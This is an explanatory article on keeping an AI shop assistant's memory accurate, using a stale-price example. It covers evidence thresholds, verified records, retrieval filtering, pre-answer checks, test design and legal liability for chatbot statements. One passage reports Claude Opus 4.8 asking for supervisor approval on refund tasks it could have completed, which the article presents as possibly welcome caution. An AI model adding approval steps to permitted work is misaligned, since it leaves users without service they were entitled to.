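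Tian, Lu and colleagues' *RGMem* (2026) supports combining evidence before changing a stored summary. It describes a system that summarises what users say over many conversations. The system waits until enough evidence has built up, then updates the main pattern and keeps important exceptions in a separate note. On both of the paper's benchmarks, the best threshold was three pieces of evidence. Lower thresholds made the system react to passing remarks, while higher ones delayed its response to real changes.

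RGMem answered 74.0% of questions correctly on PersonaMem, a test of changing user preferences, compared with 65.0% for the next-best system. On LoCoMo, a test of long conversations, RGMem scored 86.2% with GPT-4.1-mini. With the same model, Zep, the next-best memory system, scored 79.1%, and reading the whole conversation scored 87.5%. With the older GPT-4o-mini, RGMem scored 78.9% and reading the whole conversation scored 71.4%, so whether RGMem does better than reading the whole conversation depends on the model.

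These findings are compatible, because agreement helps when errors are rare and independent. If each of three independent sources is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

Suppose three independent sources are each right with probability *p*. At *p* = 0.9, the majority is right 97.2% of the time, which is better than any one source. At *p* = 0.4, it is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse. If all three are copies of one source, the majority is right exactly as often as that source. A user's remarks on separate occasions come fairly close to being independent and usually right. In Chen and colleagues' stores, by contrast, most records were false at the start, and the agent produced the later ones by reading the earlier ones.

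For the shop, a threshold of three would suit a record that a customer prefers short cables, but not a record of a price. Three saved quotations of €39 would pass the threshold although they all came from one tool reply. After 1 March, the assistants would then keep the old price until they had looked up the new one three times. The software should count separate sources rather than records, and a current reply from the price tool should outweigh any number of old quotations.

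### Who may write, and when

The simplest way to stop an assistant from treating its own past price quotes as evidence is not to let it write prices. The price system writes them, the assistants read them, and quotes go into a log for audits and refunds. However, a useful fact in a supplier's email then has to wait for someone to approve it. The rule also fails if an assistant writes "adapter €39" in a free-text note about a customer and a later search for a price returns that note.

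When a check finds that an agent has fabricated something, AWS recommends flagging everything that agent wrote during the session and telling other agents to discard what they read from it. This may hold back many accurate records. AWS offers no measurements and builds its advice around its own products, but the precaution seems reasonable for errors that are found quickly. It would have done little about the adapter, because nobody noticed the fault until days after the session that caused it.

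The shop can also add facts that it has verified itself. Chen and colleagues added 15 verified records to memory stores that began 90% false, while the agent answered 150 questions. Without these additions, 47% of runs ended with mostly false records. The share was 20% when the verified records were added at the beginning, 33% when they were added at even intervals and 40% when they were added at the end.

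A verified record increases the store from *n* to *n* + 1 records without adding a false one, so it multiplies the false share by *n*/(*n* + 1). Leaving aside the agent's own writes between checks, 15 verified records multiply the share as follows:

- **Early**, as the store grows from 10 to 25 records: 10/25 = 0.40
- **Evenly spaced**, as it grows from 10 to 160 over 150 steps: about (10/160)^(15/150) = 0.76
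- **Late**, as it grows from 145 to 160: 145/160 = 0.91

A false share of 90% would become 36%, 68% or 82% under the three schedules. All three add the same 15 records, so the timing affects the final share only because the agent's answers depend on the store. An early correction changes what the agent reads, and therefore what it writes, for the rest of the run.

The first results came from only 15 runs per schedule, so one run changes a figure by almost seven percentage points. In the same small test with 45 verified records, 7% of runs ended mostly false with early placement, 20% with even spacing and 47% with late placement, the same as with no verified records. Chen and colleagues then ran 220 runs per schedule with new facts and larger numbers of verified records. They reported the number of false records as a percentage of the most the store could have held. The table converts these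 percentages, shown in brackets, into the approximate number of false answers among the agent's 150:

| Verified records | Early | Evenly spaced | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 84 (59%) | 97 (67%) | 114 (77%) |
| 75 | 83 (58%) | 91 (63%) | 109 (74%) |
| 120 | 81 (56%) | 85 (59%) | 99 (68%) |

With no verified records, the agent gave about 118 false answers. Placing records early worked best every time, and 45 early records did about as well as 120 evenly spaced ones. But the benefit was much smaller in this larger test than in the first. With 45 early records, the agent gave 84 false answers, compared with only about 25 in 150 in the first test.

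Adding verified records early can do harm if the facts later change, as prices do. Fifteen price checks in February would have added 15 records of €39, all of them wrong from 1 March. The best time to add a verified price record is immediately after each change, and one record is enough if it replaces the old one.

### What each record must carry

A record needs its source, its date, any conditions or end date, and links to the records it depends on, so that an auditor can trace it and software can determine when to stop using it. AWS also recommends storing a confidence score and the result of the check against the source, and marking old records as invalid instead of deleting them. All this takes up storage and, if the model reads it, space in the context. The confidence score can also mislead. For example, the price tool's reply in February fully supported €39, so the record would still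 have a high score in March.

Labels help only if they distinguish true records from false ones. Chen and colleagues predicted that labelling each record with its origin would reduce the number of memory stores that ended up mostly false. Labelling did so for only two of five models, or three when compared with a larger set of unlabelled runs. One model's rate of copying false records fell from 80% to 22%, but another's rose from 31% to 58%.

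They also varied how well the labels matched the truth. Truthful labels gave better results than scrambled ones, which in turn did better than misleading ones. Scrambled labels still left stores about 86% false, well above the 66% midpoint between the results for truthful and misleading labels. Results did not improve steadily as partly accurate labels became more accurate. The tests were small, with three facts per model in the main comparisons. The tags that warned agents of bias in their memories had a similar weakness, since a poor auditor's tags sometimes increased the bias.

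"Written by the chat assistant" is a weak label for a price, because the assistant may have written both €39 and €49. "Price tool, 2 March" is better because the source and date help show whether the price is current. Where possible, the software itself should act on the label, for example by excluding every price that didn't come from the price tool, so that the result doesn't depend on how the model interprets the label.

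### Which records to retrieve

The software should filter stored records before ranking them. If it first removes expired records, invalid records and past prices, a search can't return them just because they resemble the question. But if a correct record is wrongly marked as expired or invalid, the assistant will never see it. Filtering also won't remove the old price when a price changes without notice, because nobody has marked the old record as out of date.

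Another approach is to delete records that have proved unhelpful. Xiong and colleagues deleted examples that an agent had retrieved at least five times with poor results on average. When the evaluator knew the right answers, accuracy on network attacks rose from 63.3% to 67.7%, and on health records from 38.9% to 42.7%. When a model judged the results, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, partly because the judge sometimes removed good examples.

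Deleting examples that the agent had rarely used was safer, cutting the health-record store from 1,881 examples to 379 and reducing accuracy by about one point. With the reliable evaluator, the two rules together left 248 examples and gave 42.9% accuracy. But a rarely used record, such as a note that the adapter damages one uncommon laptop, can still be essential. The rule based on results would also miss an error in the adapter's price, since customers who receive the wrong price seldom report it.

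A more predictable search can protect a store that is already mostly correct. Chen and colleagues tested this with stores in which one record in ten was false at the start. They filled some of the eight places in the context with the top-ranked records and the rest at random. With all eight places random, 45% of runs ended with a mostly false store. This fell to 15% with four top-ranked records and to none with eight, although each figure comes from only 20 runs. A predictable search also keeps a mostly false store false, so the shop should clean its records before relying on this kind of search.

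### Checks before answering or acting

A check just before the answer is the only safeguard that can catch a silent price change. It is worthwhile if

*p* · *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the information is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is, and *c* is the cost of the check. If honouring an old price costs the shop €10 and a lookup costs one cent, the lookup pays for itself once more than one stored price in 1,000 is wrong. An answer about the colour of the adapter may not need one. In Project Vend, Anthropic considered mandatory price and delivery checks among the most effective changes.

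The shop should enforce such a check in code, because telling an assistant to verify information has often had little effect. The check slows the answer, and when the price tool is down, the assistant has to say that it can't confirm the price.

A check won't catch an error if it relies on the same source as the answer. Comparing €39 with another stored quotation doesn't show that the price is correct, and a second model may make the same mistakes as the first. For payments and large orders, a person can approve the final details, but this works only if that person reads them.

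### Will better models remove the need?

Better models should make some of these safeguards less important. In Zhang and Li's test on long conversations, 34% of the stored facts were false when Qwen2.5-32B did the checking, but only 19% with the larger Llama-3.3-70B, which also kept more of the correct facts. Models copy false records less often when they already know the right answer. In the running-total test, reasoning made models much less likely to build on their earlier mistakes. A capable assistant may also look up an old price without being told to.

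Other results suggest that a model's ability alone is not enough. In the test by Chen and colleagues, all 20 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs ended mostly false, so the model's true rate of such runs in that test is probably at least 86%. Newer models may do better, especially if they can call a tool instead of relying on the store.

The strongest reason to keep some safeguards is that even a perfect reasoner can't work out information it doesn't have, such as a price that changed this morning. A better model might make the instruction to call the price tool unnecessary, but the shop would still need the tool, an accurate price list and limits on who can change it. Checks on how the assistant writes and reads its notes are more likely to become redundant. When the shop changes models, it can test whether these checks are still needed by switching them off one at a time in a test copy and counting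 the errors.

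## Testing whether the agent is reliable enough to use

Before releasing the assistant, the shop has to determine whether the whole system, including its safeguards, is reliable enough to use, and whether memory makes it better or worse.

### Four versions of one assistant

The shop can test four versions with the same model, instructions, tools and questions, changing only the memory store:

- **No memory.** The store is empty.
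- **Normal memory.** The store holds whatever the assistant saved during several weeks of test conversations.
- **Correct memory.** A person has checked every record against its source, removed the wrong ones and added the missing ones.
- **Planted errors.** The store is a copy of the correct memory in which the tester has made certain records wrong.

Suppose the tester sets the date to 2 March and asks 300 questions about the prices of 30 products, with planted errors for 12 of them. The four versions answer 94%, 90%, 97% and 62% of the questions correctly. These invented results give five useful figures:

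| Comparison | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Normal memory − no memory | −4 points | Whether the memory helps as it stands |
| Correct memory − no memory | +3 points | The most that a perfect store could add |
| Correct memory − normal memory | 7 points | The cost of wrong and missing records |
| Correct memory − planted errors | 35 points | How readily the assistant follows a wrong record |
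| 100% − correct memory | 3 points | Errors with causes outside the store, such as a skipped tool call |

If the planted errors affected only the 12 products they were about, accuracy on those products fell by 87.5 points, which would mean the assistant follows almost every wrong record. Even a memory with no errors would raise accuracy by only three points, so the shop would do better to keep prices out of memory.

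The answer may differ for facts that the assistant can't look up, such as a customer's delivery instructions, so the shop should score each kind of fact separately. It should also stop the assistant from saving anything during these comparisons.

### When memory paid for itself

*When Does Memory Help?* reports a similar comparison, with costs, for simulated customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In one session, a user might agree on a partial refund but tell the agent not to issue it yet. In a later session, the agent has to issue the refund without being told the amount again. Harder tasks required several facts, or one that the user had since revised. Software checked that the agent could get the facts only from memory, and counted a task as successful only if the agent's tool calls produced the right result.

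Without memory, GPT-4.1-mini completed none of the tasks that depended on earlier sessions, but it completed 83–100% of the others. Every kind of memory tested raised success on the simplest dependent tasks by 55–100 percentage points.

The table gives the range of success rates on revised facts across three models and the three kinds of work. The costs are for GPT-4.1-mini on simple customer-support tasks, and include running the memory:

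| Memory | Success on revised facts | Cost per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–5% | $0.46 |
| Full transcripts of earlier sessions | 100% | $1.26 |
| Similarity search of earlier sessions | 30–95% | $0.73 |
| Summary rewritten after each session | 80–100% | $0.95 |
| Fact store that overwrites old values | 70–100% | $0.66 |

The fact store did better than the search on revised facts because it normally held only the latest value, while the search returned old and new values together, without dates. In the first round of tests, the search found the current value in 55 revised-fact tasks, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Combining the search with the fact store was worse than using the fact store alone because the search reintroduced the old values.

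Full transcripts also worked, probably because their order made the latest value clear, so overwriting isn't the only solution. Summaries did well partly because each series had only four to six sessions, too few for repeated rewriting to degrade them much.

Memory pays for itself if

*v* · Δ*s* > Δ*c*

where *v* is the value of a completed task, Δ*s* is the increase in the success rate and Δ*c* is the extra cost per task. For the fact store in customer support, the break-even value was about a fiftieth of a cent. Full transcripts were never the most economical choice. The best memory for each kind of work produced 2.7 to 3.9 times as many extra successes per dollar.

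This calculation favours memory, because the tasks were impossible without it and the formula leaves out the harm from wrong actions. At €10 for each wrong price, one extra wrong quotation per 1,000 questions would cost the shop far more than running the memory. The researchers measured some of this harm by planting outdated records in the customer-support tests. When 30% of the records were outdated, success with the combined memory fell by 25 points, the only statistically clear drop.

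An agent that remembers correctly can also fail a task because it is deliberately cautious. With full transcripts, Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75% of the revised-refund tasks. It recalled the right amounts but sometimes asked for a supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for the change was its own earlier messages. A shop might well want that behaviour, so a tester should read the failed conversations before blaming the memory.

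### Tasks where memory saves work

Memory can also help when an agent could find the information again, but only with a lot of work. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) tested three memory systems in six business environments, and all 18 combinations did better than an agent without memory. In the environment where finding information took the most work, tool calls fell from 71.6 to between 17.7 and 19.3. The two kinds of memory that retrieve selected records cut the cost there from $54.30 to $7–9 per run. Fewer searches sometimes also led to more correct answers, because the agent had enough budget left to finish the task. These costs cover only the agent doing the tasks, so the cost of building the memory may reduce the savings.

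A strong model may get similar benefits by searching the original conversations. *MemoryTax* (2026) compared the memory systems Mem0 and Zep with coding agents that search the original conversation using their own tools. With Claude Opus 5.5, the coding agent Pi offered the best combination of cost and accuracy. But the test used only one long conversation, and photo captions that only the coding agents could read accounted for all but one of the correct answers by which Pi led. This justifies testing a fifth version of the shop's assistant, one that searches the original logs, but not abandoning stored records.

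### How many tests are 300 answers?

If an assistant answers 300 independent questions without a mistake, its true error rate is probably below 1%. This is because an assistant with error rate *p* would answer all *n* questions correctly with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper bound on *p* of about 3/*n*.

But the shop's 300 questions cover only 30 products, with ten questions about each. If the assistant has the right record for a cable, it will probably answer all ten questions about the cable correctly, and the last nine add little evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey statistics to tests of AI models:

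*n*_eff = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Here *m* is the number of answers per product and ρ is the correlation between answers about the same product. With ρ = 0.8, the 300 answers carry about as much information as 37 independent ones (300/8.2), so the upper bound on the error rate rises from about 1% to about 8%.

This is an approximation because, as Kaur points out, the correction describes how clustering affects the variance and doesn't produce a true sample size. A beta-binomial model, which lets the error rate vary between products, gives an upper bound of about 6% for the same figures. The shop can't estimate the correlation from a perfect score, because there are no errors to compare, so it has to estimate it from an earlier test or assume a cautiously high value.

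Asking more questions about the same products adds little evidence. With 100 questions about each of the 30 products, the effective sample size rises only from 36.6 to 37.4. One question about each of 300 products would give much better evidence, although a shared fault, such as an outdated price list, could still make many of the answers wrong together. Asking the chat, email and quotation assistants the same question doesn't triple the evidence, because all three read the same records.

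Real tests show the same effect. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 2,400 answers to 120 prompts and calculated that they were worth 407 independent answers, even though the correlation between answers to the same prompt was only 0.258. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ratings on one benchmark.

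The test questions also have to resemble those that customers ask. Kaur notes that a perfect score on one set of questions puts no limit on the error rate for a different set. For example, if no test question assumes the old price, the test shows little about how the agent will answer customers who write "since the adapter is €39".

### Several fresh starts

All 300 questions may also depend on a single history of the memory store. In *When Does Memory Help?*, an agent with the same model and similarity search completed 45%, 90% and 75% of one set of tasks involving revised facts in three runs with different random seeds. The success rate a developer reported from a single run would therefore have depended heavily on the seed.

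An agent that writes its own memory needs this check even more, because identical agents can end up with mostly true or mostly false stores. For each fresh start, the shop should empty the store, reorder the test conversations and let the assistant rebuild its memory. Copying a finished store and asking the questions again doesn't count as a fresh start. Kaur similarly requires an independent repeat to begin with nothing carried over from the previous one.

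The shop should report every result, including the worst. Suppose five fresh starts give 98%, 97%, 99%, 98% and 61%. Someone who saw only the average, 90.6%, couldn't tell that one of the five assistants was unusable.

Five starts can easily miss such a failure. If one memory history in five goes badly wrong, the chance that all five starts go well is 0.8⁵, or 33%. A shop needs 14 starts to have at least a 95% chance of seeing a bad result. If it can't run that many, it can limit what the assistant writes to memory, which should make the histories more alike.

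The shop should set the pass mark before it sees the results. For example, it might require no wrong prices for 300 different products, at least 95% accuracy on every fresh start, and a benefit from memory that exceeds its cost. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the memory software.

### What to watch after release

An assistant that passes in February can fail in March because the world has changed. Four measurements would help the shop notice:

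| Measurement | How to take it | In the adapter case |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that differ from the source system | Compare each quoted price with the price list at the time of the answer | €39 quoted, €49 listed |
| Repeated identical errors | Group wrong answers by product, value and the record behind them | 60 wrong quotations, one record |
| Age of records | For each kind of fact, count answers that used a record past its time limit | A price record past its end date |
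| Time to correction | Measure from the change in the source to the last wrong answer | 36 hours |

The comparison has to use the price list rather than the memory store. If an assistant can edit the price list, the comparison has to use another source. For facts with no source system, such as a customer's preferences, staff can check a sample of them with the customers.

Grouping the errors lets staff count the causes separately from the customers affected. If one record leads to 60 incorrect quotations of €39, staff have one record to correct but may owe apologies to as many as 60 customers. Repetition also makes an error easier to find. If staff check a random 5% of answers, they have a 5% chance of finding an error that occurs once, but a 92% chance of finding at least one of 50 identical errors.

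The average age of records can hide a dangerously old price, because hundreds of new records will outweigh it. Time to correction should be measured from when the price changes, not from when a customer complains. If an agent gives 40 wrong quotations a day, it will give 60 before a correction at 36 hours, but only one or two before a correction at one hour.

### Who answers for a wrong price?

Courts and regulators have so far tended to hold businesses responsible for what their assistants tell customers. An early example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. According to a linked page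 on the same website, passengers could not apply after travelling.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and customers had no reason to check one part against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 for the difference in fares.

On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany reached a similar conclusion about a company offering cosmetic treatments, whose chatbot had falsely described the company's two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. In the judgment, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that brought the case, the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own commercial conduct. The company argued unsuccessfully that the chatbot worked autonomously, that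 its source material contained no such claim and that users know AI makes mistakes. The court noted that the company had easily blocked the false answers after a complaint, and found that many consumers place particular trust in a computer's answer.

The shop therefore can't count on a correct price list to excuse a wrong answer. But the court in the German case ordered an end to the false claims and did not award compensation to a customer. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the ruling as open to appeal in June. Later in May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held a search company responsible for false statements about businesses in its AI-generated summaries, which the court treated as the company's own content.

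Britain's Competition and Markets Authority published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* in March 2026. Under this guidance, a business is responsible for its agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company built the agent. The business must answer questions about prices accurately, test and monitor the agent, and correct problems quickly, especially when many customers could be affected. Breaching consumer law can lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

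The comparison with an employee applies to the business's duty to consumers, but not to every legal route to compensation. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, concludes in a legal statement that an AI tool isn't a person, so a business can't be vicariously liable for it as it can for an employee. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a court would probably still treat statements by a chatbot on a business's website as the business's own. In a negligence claim, the court should look for carelessness in design, testing and deployment. The Taskforce's statement is not binding, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes, but courts are likely to consider it.

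Records of the acceptance test, monitoring and repairs could therefore help the shop defend a negligence claim in England. They might not help in a case like the one in Hamm, where the court held the company liable for its own misleading statement without requiring proof of carelessness.

A shop that quotes €39 for an adapter by mistake may have to sell it at that price, depending on local contract law and on what the shop and the customer had agreed. None of these decisions settles that question. If an outside company supplied the assistant, its contract with the shop may determine which of them pays, but under the CMA's guidance the shop remains responsible to the customer.
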